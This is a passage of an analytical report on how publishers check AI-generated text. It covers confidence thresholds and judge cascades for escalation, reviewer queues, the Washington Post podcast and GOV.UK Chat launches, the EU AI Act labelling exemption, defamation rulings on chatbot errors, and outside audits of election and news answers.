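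A poorly chosen passage could make reviewers perform worse. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct. A genuine quotation that doesn't fully support its claim, like many in Zhang and colleagues' medical test, might also falsely reassure a reviewer. Showing a source beside each claim doesn't reveal omissions, so the reviewer also needs the whole article.

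### Reviewers who usually disagree

In Community Notes, users of the social network X write short notes to add context to posts. A note becomes public only if enough people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings find it helpful. Since 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, and human raters decide which of them appear.

X's rule for publishing a note is stricter than a simple majority, because one side can't publish a note by outnumbering the other. X compares raters by their past ratings, which makes sense because Wang and colleagues found that demographic traits explain very little of people's disagreement about offensive text. But two people with opposite politics can both accept a wrong date if it favors neither side and they don't look it up. The rule can also keep an accurate note hidden because one side dislikes it.

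A publisher could require two reviewers who have often disagreed about slant to approve each summary of a political story. For dates, figures and quotations, it would be more useful to have one of them check the summary against the source.

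## When an output is passed up to a stronger checker or a person

A publisher may escalate an output because the first checker is unsure about it, or because a fault in it would do serious harm.

### Uncertainty and severity

A publisher can weigh both in a single comparison. It should escalate an output if:

chance of a fault × cost of publishing it > cost of a review

If a review takes four minutes and fixing a published fault takes 600, as in Lijo's example, the publisher should escalate anything with more than a 0.67 percent chance of being faulty. For a libel that takes ten times as long to fix, the limit is 0.067 percent, or one in 1,500, so someone should read a summary even if a checker is 99.9 percent sure it isn't libellous. These limits assume that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only 70 percent, both limits rise by about 40 percent.

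A rule based on uncertainty alone would publish that summary unread. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), which covers users' posts on Facebook and Instagram, describes software that may remove a post it rates as almost certain to break the rules. Otherwise, the software ranks the post for human review by how much harm it could do and how fast it is spreading, as well as how likely it is to break the rules.

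A checker's confidence also covers only what it checks. Suppose a summary says a mayor took a bribe, but the article says her predecessor did. A screen for offensive language will confidently pass the summary. A claim checker may also confidently pass it, because the mayor, the bribe and the correct sum all appear in the article.

The invented news service could escalate every summary on a risky topic, whatever the checker's score. But 5,000 of its summaries each day accuse a named person of something or give health advice, and human reviewers would need 333 hours to check them at four minutes each. The service would need a stronger model to check most of them first, and a way to decide when to trust that model.

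### Choosing the confidence threshold

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. In its method, selective evaluation, a language model acts as a judge and predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The judge abstains when its confidence is below the threshold.

For each case x, the judge produces a verdict f(x) and a confidence c(x) between 0 and 1. The verdict counts only if c(x) is at least a threshold, λ. The user chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and the method looks for a λ that satisfies:

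P(f(x) = human verdict | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The search uses a few hundred cases that people have already labelled:

1. Start with a high threshold.
2. Count the labelled cases at or above it (n), and how many of those the judge got wrong according to people (k).
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This is the largest rate at which a random sample of n cases would still have a probability of at least δ of containing k disagreements or fewer.
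4. If the upper limit is no higher than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last threshold that passed.

δ is the accepted risk that the chosen threshold misses the target because the labelled cases happened to be easy. In this invented example, α and δ are both 10 percent:

| Threshold | Cases at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
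| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8% | 10.4% |

The search stops at 0.85 and selects 0.90. The observed rate at 0.85 is 8 percent, but 300 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above 10 percent. If people labelled 500 cases in all, the judge decides 200 of them, a coverage of 40 percent.

Without the labelling, a threshold of 0.90 does not reliably give 90 percent agreement with people, because the probability that a model assigns to its own verdict tends to be too high. When Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 on pairs of summaries, it reached the target in only 42 percent of 1,000 runs. They got a better measure of confidence by showing the model examples of several people's past choices, asking it to predict each person's verdict, and averaging the results. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between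 its confidence and its actual agreement with people.

### Cheap judges first

Jung and colleagues also arranged judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged each case first. If it wasn't confident, the case went to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 wasn't confident, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 wasn't confident, the cascade abstained. The researchers set each judge's threshold using only the labelled cases on which the earlier judges had abstained. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed α if none of theirs does. To keep the total risk of failure within δ, they allowed each judge a risk of δ/3.

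On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' requests with pairs of chatbot answers, the cascade decided 79.1 percent of cases and agreed with people on more than 80 percent of those. The two cheaper models made 88.1 percent of the decisions. When GPT-4 judged every case alone, it agreed with people about 78 percent of the time.

Stricter targets leave far more cases for people to judge. With a 90 percent target on summaries of online posts, the share of cases the cascade decided fell to 55.7 percent. It met the target in 90.8 percent of runs, just above the 90 percent minimum expected with δ at 10 percent. The cases it left undecided were also harder for people to agree on. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 82 percent of annotators chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90 percent in the cases it decided.

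The savings depend on how the judges measure confidence. Simulating five people's verdicts takes five requests per judge, and at an 85 percent target the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one simulated person, the cascade cost about a third less than GPT-4, and coverage was slightly lower.

A cascade can't fix a mistake that its first judge makes with confidence, because the case never reaches the next judge. Even if it did, the next model might make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by Jev, a cheap and fast judging model. Three language models judged the same cases, and 96 to 97 percent of their verdicts matched Jev's. Some of the 84 may be errors in the human labels rather than in Jev's verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises research in which a cascade that starts with Jev saves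 money but barely beats the best single judge.

### What later methods changed

Some researchers have applied the idea to other kinds of checker. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes a 2025 method that uses a reward model to score answers first and sends only the uncertain comparisons to a strong language model.

Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, which can make them confident and wrong. To measure confidence better, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and averages the two probabilities. If the judge picks the first answer each time, the average moves towards 50 percent and the judge is more likely to abstain. At the same error limit, *SCOPE* accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines did.

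Their guarantee is also weaker, because it keeps the error rate below the limit only on average over possible sets of labelled cases. Jung and colleagues' method limits the chance that any one set produces a threshold that lets the error rate exceed the limit. A publisher normally labels one set and uses it for months, so Jung and colleagues' guarantee is more useful.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator and uses it in the same kind of cascade. With an 85 percent target, this cascade met the target in 94.8 percent of runs on one dataset but only 51.6 percent on another, where it still outperformed the alternatives tested. A publisher should therefore check any such guarantee on fresh labelled examples. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the method from two answers to several by first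 narrowing them to a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer.

For misleading content, the most relevant change is to judge facts instead of preferences. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had small models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. If a judge had low confidence in its verdict, it searched the web and tried again, then abstained if its confidence was still low. With a 20 percent error limit, searching raised the share of answers one judge ruled on from 7 to 82 percent, on a set of Google users' questions.

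A 20 percent error rate is far too high for most publishers. With a 5 percent limit, no judge decided more than 21 percent of the cases in any of the four test sets, even with web searches. Larger models would probably do better, but strict limits will always mean abstaining on some cases. If a checker is wrong on 20 percent of all cases and the publisher accepts errors in 5 percent of the cases it decides, the checker has to abstain on at least (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 16 percent. It could abstain on that few only if it could identify exactly which of its verdicts were wrong.

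### What the guarantee does not cover

Jung and colleagues' judge chose the better of two answers. Its choices could match people's perfectly even if both answers contained the same false claim. To use the method to check individual items, a publisher would have to replace the preferences with pass or fail labels.

Even then, the guarantee would cover only agreement with the people who supplied the labels. A model calibrated on approvals from the doctors in Biro's study could meet a high agreement target by missing the same errors they missed. The labels should therefore come from careful checks against the source, or from errors the publisher planted.

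Because faults are rare at the news service, a model that confidently passed every summary would easily meet a 95 percent agreement target and catch nothing. The service should instead use a separate set of summaries with known faults to limit the share of faulty summaries that the model passes without escalation. If the model confidently passes none of 45 faulty summaries chosen at random, the service can say with 90 percent confidence that the model passes fewer than 5 percent of such summaries.

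The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, though it can survive modest changes. When Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, the cascade still met its targets in more than 90 percent of runs. Bigger changes are riskier. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a related method on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, and found that when thresholds set on one dataset were used on another, the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 cases.

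*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring the thresholds on recent data and recalculating them if they drift. This takes little compute, but the publisher has to keep labelling recent outputs. These have to include some that the checker passed with high confidence, because if people see only escalated items, nobody will notice when the checker starts making errors with high confidence.

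### The news service's queue

Research on selective evaluation mostly stops at the point where the judge abstains. For a publisher, that is where the queue starts.

The news service's screen flags 2,880 summaries a day, of which 900 are faulty. Suppose the service doubles the time for each review to four minutes, so that reviewers can compare the summary with the article. The reviews then take 2,880 × 4 = 11,520 minutes, or 192 hours, a day, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for 24 people.

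Reviewers also approve some faulty summaries, particularly fluent ones with nothing obviously wrong. If they approve 30 percent of the 900, 270 faults get through in addition to the 100 that the screen missed, for a total of 370 a day. The screen's recall is 90 percent, but the recall of the whole process is 0.90 × 0.70, or 63 percent.

Better reviewing would help the service more than a better screen. If the screen caught 95 percent of faults, reviewers would see 50 more and catch 35 of them, so missed faults would fall from 370 to 335. Halving the share of faulty summaries that reviewers approve would cut missed faults to 235.

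A better escalation rule can also shorten the queue. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to predict when a moderation model's verdict is wrong. It uses the probabilities behind the verdict, the moderation model's stated confidence and whether the moderation model labeled the case inconclusive. In a test with GPT-4o mini on about 900 verdicts, 150 of them wrong, a simple rule based on the gap between the two most probable answers escalated 331 verdicts. The trained model escalated 148, fewer than half as many, and the costs reported in the paper imply that both caught about 100 of the errors.

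The gain was less consistent on short videos. For two of the nine moderation models, using the trained model cost more than trusting every verdict. The researchers' cost formula also counts the saving from each caught error twice, so it overestimates the money saved compared with never escalating.

The system also routes uncertain items according to why they are uncertain. If evidence is missing, for instance because a video frame is unclear, the item goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy doesn't cover the case, it goes to the people who write the policy. If reviewers handled these policy gaps themselves, they might have to settle the same one hundreds of times, and not always in the same way.

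### More flags than reviewers can handle

Suppose the service has only 20 reviewers. They can check 2,400 summaries a day, which leaves 480 over. If these are held for later review, 4,800 will be waiting after ten days. By Little's law, the average wait is the backlog divided by the number of items reviewed per day, so a new summary will then take two days to reach a reviewer, by which time few readers will want it.

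The service therefore needs a default for summaries that nobody has time to read. If the leftovers contain the usual mix of good and faulty summaries, the results look like this:

| Arrangement | Faulty summaries published a day | Good summaries withheld a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 reviewers, no leftovers | 370 | 0 |
| 20 reviewers, leftovers published | 475 | 0 |
| 20 reviewers, leftovers blocked | 325 | 330 |

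Blocking lets fewer faults through than hiring enough reviewers would, because reviewers approve some of the faulty summaries they read. But it also stops 330 good summaries a day from being published. That is probably acceptable for a news service, since an article can run without a summary, but blocking is a poor default for flood warnings.

Managers might instead ask the 20 reviewers to clear the whole queue by spending only three minutes and 20 seconds on each summary. If rushing leads them to approve more than about 42 percent of the faulty summaries, more faults will get through than if the service published the leftovers unread. The damage is also harder to see, because every published summary still has a reviewer's approval. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI-generated material institutions have to review, calls this an invisible collapse of review quality.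 It recommends capping what enters the queue, so that someone has to decide openly what won't be reviewed.

Reading the riskiest summaries first can also reduce the number of missed faults. If only 5 percent of the leftovers are then faulty, publishing them adds 17 missed faults a day, instead of 105, to the original 370. The service can also set the default by severity, blocking unread summaries that accuse someone of a crime but publishing unread sports summaries.

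The escalation rule can take account of the backlog. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes escalating an answer only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review plus the delay it causes for later cases. As the queue gets longer, the system escalates fewer answers, and when the queue is full, it has to accept the model's answer. In simulations with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts couldn't keep up. But the method assumes that experts are always right and that all errors are equally serious. A publisher would have to weight errors by severity, or a long queue could lead the system to publish a probable libel without review.

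### Escalation at Meta

Meta has published an unusually detailed escalation procedure, though it covers users' posts rather than generated content. Its cross-check system gives extra review to some posts that software or a reviewer has flagged, mainly to avoid wrongly removing them. *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes two routes. Posts from listed users, such as politicians and journalists, typically go first to a regional team. If that team finds a violation, an escalations team checks the decision, and in rare cases the company's leadership reviews it. For other users, software ranks posts by factors such as topic sensitivity, predicted audience and the chance that the flag is wrong, and contractors or the regional team usually review them.

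A separate system sends some decisions back for more reviews until a majority agrees. It requires more reviews for posts that could do more harm or have had many views.

Cross-check also shows the harm a bad default can do, because a listed user's post stayed visible while it waited for review. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reported in December 2022 that decisions on such posts could take more than five days on average, partly because Meta had more posts than it could review. In one case, intimate images posted without consent received 56 million views before Meta removed them. The company blamed a backlog, according to the Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*.

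The Board recommended hiding the most serious posts during review and hiring enough reviewers to handle the number of flags. Meta later cleared the backlog. For 90 percent of cases, the time to a final decision fell by 96 percent between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

Meta (2026) said in March that it would give AI a wider role in moderation but that people would remain central to the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

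A publisher of generated content shouldn't copy Meta's cross-check procedure unchanged. If Meta's regional team finds a listed user's post acceptable, the escalations team generally doesn't look at it, so the second review catches false alarms but not missed faults. That suits a platform worried about silencing a journalist. A news service loses little by withholding a good summary, so it should let one reviewer reject a summary but require a second to approve any that accuses someone of a crime.

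## Who decides to publish and who answers for the result

Escalating a doubtful output helps only if the person who receives it is willing to stop publication. The same is true of a release test, because managers can launch a product even after testers find that most of its output is faulty.

### The Washington Post's podcast

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", a personalised podcast in its app. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, reports that one language model rewrites a story as a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice reads the result. According to Digiday, the product team also built an algorithm to score the podcast on factual accuracy, attribution, tone of voice and how engaging it was.

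People also tested the scripts in three rounds, and between 68 and 84 percent of the scripts failed, according to an internal review described by Tani. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product review team recommended launching anyway. It planned to label the podcast as a work in progress and fix the remaining problems together with the newsroom.

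The failure rate probably overstates how bad the scripts were, because testers had to fail doubtful ones to give the company the fullest possible list of problems. But even if half the failures in the best round were only doubts, a third of the scripts would still have had a definite fault. By comparison, China's standard allows one unacceptable answer in ten, on questions chosen to provoke such answers.

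The Post's reviewers doubted that the easiest fix would work, and that doubt was a better reason to delay than the failure rate. A team that knows how to fix a fault can launch a few weeks late, but the Post was left to redesign the system, have people check the scripts, drop the product or publish the errors.

Staff found mistakes within 48 hours of the release. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, lists mispronounced words, invented or misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's view as the newspaper's own. If the company's description of its process is accurate, the second model had already passed these scripts.

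Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". One editor wrote that the paper should pull the tool immediately, and some in the newsroom said a journalist who made such mistakes could be fired. The newsroom union pointed out that the Post corrects errors in its articles, and asked why it should support technology held to "a different, lower standard".

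The company defended the podcast as a beta, a version still being tested. In TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*, a spokesperson said that products get a full launch only if they prove successful for customers. A note in the app advised listeners to "verify information" against the original articles. A product executive at a rival news organisation also thought the launch was justified, because users often ask for personalisation.

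This defence has some merit, because a beta can reveal problems that staff would never find. But success with customers is a poor test of accuracy, since a listener can enjoy an episode without realising that a quotation in it is invented. The Post also planned to promote the podcast to subscribers through app notifications, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a test. And few people who listen to the news on their way to work will read the articles to check it.

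The Post kept the podcast. *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (Me, Myself, and AI, 2026), a May interview with the paper's chief technology officer, still described personalised podcasts as an experiment. *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (McQuarrie, 2026) listed the product as available to registered app users that June. Neither source gives a new failure rate, so it isn't clear whether the scripts have improved.

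### GOV.UK Chat's staged release

The British government released its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, much more slowly. The chatbot answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services using official guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, widened access in stages:

| Stage | Who used it |
|---|---|
| Two public pilots, from 2024 | More than 10,000 people, who asked 26,000 questions |
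| Soft launch in the GOV.UK app, March 2026 | More than 7,800 people, who asked over 15,000 questions |
| Official launch in the app, May 2026 | Any of the app's 563,000 registered users who opted in |
| Release on the GOV.UK website | Planned for later in 2026 |

The pilot figures come from GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the soft-launch figures from Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*, and the number of registered users from Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

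According to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*, accuracy rose from 76 percent in an early benchmark to 90 percent. The share of inaccurate answers therefore fell by more than half. GDS said the pilot findings made it confident enough to open the chatbot to everyone with the app.

Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* adds that staff reviewed more than 1,000 pairs of questions and answers by hand. If the 90 percent figure comes from a random sample of that size, its margin of error is about two percentage points. The chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope, so it wasn't avoiding mistakes by refusing most questions. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and GDS accepted this delay in return for better accuracy.

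One inaccurate answer in ten is still a lot when people are asking about their taxes. If the rate held during the soft launch, as many as 1,500 of the answers were inaccurate. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the chatbot after its launch and found it helpful for pointing people to the right guidance, but warned that its accuracy may still be limited. In August 2026, GDS still called the chatbot "an experimental AI tool" in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

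GDS, like the Post, therefore released a product it knew made mistakes. Its 90 percent figure can't be compared directly with the Post's failure rates because the two used different standards. A clearer difference is that GDS improved the chatbot and measured it again before letting more people use it, while the Post launched after its own review had found no easy way to improve the scripts.

A publisher can make launch decisions harder to sway by setting a pass mark before the first test. It should also give someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, such as a standards editor, the power to stop the launch. Senior managers who want to overrule that person should put their reasons in writing and sign them.

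### The EU's labelling rule

European law also gives publishers a reason to name who is responsible. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but exempts text that has had human review or editorial control and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility.

One of the European Commission's examples of text that the rule covers is an AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. The invented Harwick summary closely resembles this example.

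Lawmakers gave developers of existing AI systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but publishers have had to label text since 2 August. The labelling rule applies to text published from that date, even if a model wrote it in July. Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

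The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, explains how publishers can comply. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, where member states are represented, have since judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. The authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code and will probably ask other publishers for more information.

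Under the code, media companies already subject to editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing review procedures. Other signatories must set up a policy for human review or editorial control before publication, name whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the procedures and staff they use for review. They don't have to document the review of each text.

### Careful review or nominal sign-off

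The exemption can be read as a reward for careful review. Under the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover articles that an AI system reviews and a human editor checks only for grammar. Editorial control means an editor can approve, change or reject the substance of a text and uses that power in practice. *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, calls this "a high bar" and advises publishers to document their workflows. Signing the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

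The condition about responsibility strengthens this reading. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the public must be able to find their contact details. An editor who might have to defend a text in court has a good reason to check it first.

The other reading is that the exemption rewards editorial sign-off, whether or not anyone has checked the text. A publisher that expects an AI label to put readers off can avoid the label by saying that an editor approved the text. Since the code doesn't require a record of each review, an inspector may see only a sensible policy and a named editor. If a website publishes 60 articles a day and has one editor, that editor has eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The inspector can't tell from the policy whether the editor checked the facts or approved the articles without checking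 them.

Comparing a large publisher's staffing with its output could show that its review is nominal. The news service's 24 reviewers read only the flagged summaries, and it would need 833 to read all 100,000 at the same speed. Nobody reads the 97,120 summaries that pass its screen, so they need a label if they concern matters of public interest. But a regulated media company can rely on its existing procedures, so under the code it wouldn't have to provide the staffing overview that would make the shortfall obvious.

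The Commission's standard for review is therefore strict, but the code requires only weak evidence that review took place. Until authorities ask for proof that someone reviewed particular texts, a publisher that signs off without reading has a fair chance of not being caught. An honest publisher can protect itself by recording who reviewed each text, which sources they opened and which version they approved. The code allows signatories to keep extra records like these.

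Even genuine review doesn't guarantee accuracy, since experienced people miss many errors in fluent text. The exemption depends on how a publisher checked a text, not on whether the text is right, so a carefully reviewed summary can go without a label even if it gives a wrong date. A summary that nobody read needs a label even if it has no errors. According to the code, the label tells readers where a text came from, not whether they can trust it, and labelling doesn't exempt a publisher from other laws, such as those that protect people's reputations.

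### What courts have decided about disclaimers

In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case about a false accusation by ChatGPT. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked the chatbot to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters was involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

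報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, gives three of the court's reasons. Riehl hadn't believed the accusation, and a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent, and he hadn't proved any harm. He had argued that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable for errors without proof of fault.

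Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much the disclaimer mattered. Polity's *Who is to blame when AI defames?* (2026) presents the warning under ChatGPT's prompt box as the main basis for the decision. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) emphasises that Riehl, the user, knew ChatGPT might make things up. The second reading offers publishers much less protection, because many readers won't be as well informed as Riehl. The court also had other reasons to rule for OpenAI, so the case doesn't establish that a disclaimer is enough by itself.

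A German court was much less receptive to the argument that users should know better. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making false claims about a publishing house and a related company in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", the overview answered "yes" and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. It also connected the publisher with another firm, but none of the linked pages made that connection.

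The court treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's pages. It reasoned that Google could have compared the text with the pages it was based on, which is what an automatic claim check does. Such a check might well have caught the error, since the first source, the law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't usually free its maker from liability. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article. Nothing in the overview suggested that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if they had to check every link.

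The court also considered whether Google might have a duty to check only after someone complained. That limit wouldn't have helped Google, because the publisher's lawyers had complained by email and then through Google's online form, and a search eight days after the first complaint still produced a similar text.

The ruling was an interim injunction, a temporary order to stop making the claims, and awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal and argued that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, so it is too early to treat the decision as settled German law. The ruling also leaves open whether a prominent warning in the overview would have changed the outcome.

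Other American cases have so far produced little guidance. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August for an undisclosed sum, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and invented facts in its AI. He then sued Google over false accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let that case continue but did not decide whether Google was liable, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge said ordinary defamation precedents were enough to decide the case at this early stage.

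Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has perhaps the clearest claim of financial harm. It alleges that a Google overview described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The company is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel. In January 2026, a federal court sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. As of mid-November, 報新聞 had found no report of a ruling on whether the overview was defamatory.

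A newspaper should be cautious about relying on the Georgia decision. Riehl was using a chatbot that warned of errors, and he could check its answer against the lawsuit. Someone who hears a quotation in a Washington Post podcast has good reason to think that a journalist checked it. A note that says "verify information" might help the newspaper in court, but probably not as much as the chatbot's warnings helped OpenAI.

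Test results could also count against a publisher. Knowing that chatbots sometimes make mistakes wasn't enough to make OpenAI negligent. But a company whose testers had repeatedly found invented quotations in its product would have much more specific knowledge, and a claimant's lawyers would surely want to see the review. Testing less to avoid creating such evidence would also be risky. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because it could have checked the overview and hadn't.

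## What still reaches the public

Once a product is public, people outside the company can test it for faults that got past the company's audits. They can count the faults that users would have seen, but they can't see the ones the company blocked, and they usually can't tell which check failed.

### Seven chatbots before the midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI products answered voters' questions. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features in Google Search. The testers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what people type.

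In an October sample, 13.9 percent of AI platforms' answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The testers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. They had collected 151,872 answers by then, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

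Accuracy varied more by product than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers about voting, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the testers had done part of their research through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers answered that they had internally compared Claude's responses from the developer interface with those from the web version and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, includes both positions but gives no figures from the comparison.

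Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can add instructions and filters to its own app that don't apply to a developer's requests. But it matters less for the overall result. If each product gave the same number of answers, leaving Claude out would lower the error rate only from about 14 to about 11 percent.

A system can also fail voters by not giving a usable answer. When the testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

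There may have been less progress than it appears since January 2024, when about 50 experts tested five models on election questions. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One model invented a way for Californians to vote by text message. The experts also objected to Claude calling fraud allegations in Georgia "a complex political issue", which a check of dates and deadlines would not flag. They too used developer interfaces, and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers can differ from those on the web.

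### Why similar tests give different results

Several other groups tested election answers in the same year, and their headline results range from about a third to nine in ten. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a May report by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. In September, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) described a study that counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones.

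| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Study described by Nix | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

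The tests used different questions and products, so the criteria don't explain all the differences in their results. But the two groups with two results each in the table got very different figures from the same kind of answers just by changing their criteria.

*One note in three* (2026) isolates this effect more cleanly. Its researchers tested three AI scribes, products that listen to medical consultations and write the notes. When they changed only the review standard, the share of the 565 notes they flagged rose from 28 to 97 percent. A company can use the same effect to make its product look good. One scribe vendor advertises that its product captures 90.2 percent of the relevant information, but counts an omission as a defect only if it is major or critical.

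Outside tests are most useful for tracking progress when the same people repeat them with the same questions and criteria. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers nearly 1,000 answers from two rounds of testing, in the fall of 2025 and the following winter. The answers improved, but the chatbots still directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A grader who looks only for false statements would miss that omission, since an accurate answer can still fail to tell voters where to check for later changes.

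### News answers

In the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded four AI assistants' answers to news questions. They found a significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, which has become the standard figure for the unreliability of AI news. According to EBU (2025) and later coverage, about 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, and an answer could have both.

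Anyone who says that 45 percent of the answers are false is therefore more than doubling the study's figure for serious inaccuracy.

The answers also date from mid-2025 and came from free products that have changed since. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results when it called for new rules on AI in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). It appears not to have published a repeat by then. The EBU noted some improvement since a smaller test the BBC ran earlier in 2025, but the later test added so many broadcasters that a direct comparison is unreliable.

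Newer work suggests the remaining faults may be harder to count. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. An automatic claim check would pass many such answers because each statement has support.

### Google's search summaries

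The startup Oumi tested whether the summaries in Google's AI Overviews were correct by running 4,326 searches for The New York Times. The searches were based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions with known answers. Search Engine Land reports that the summaries were right 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model.

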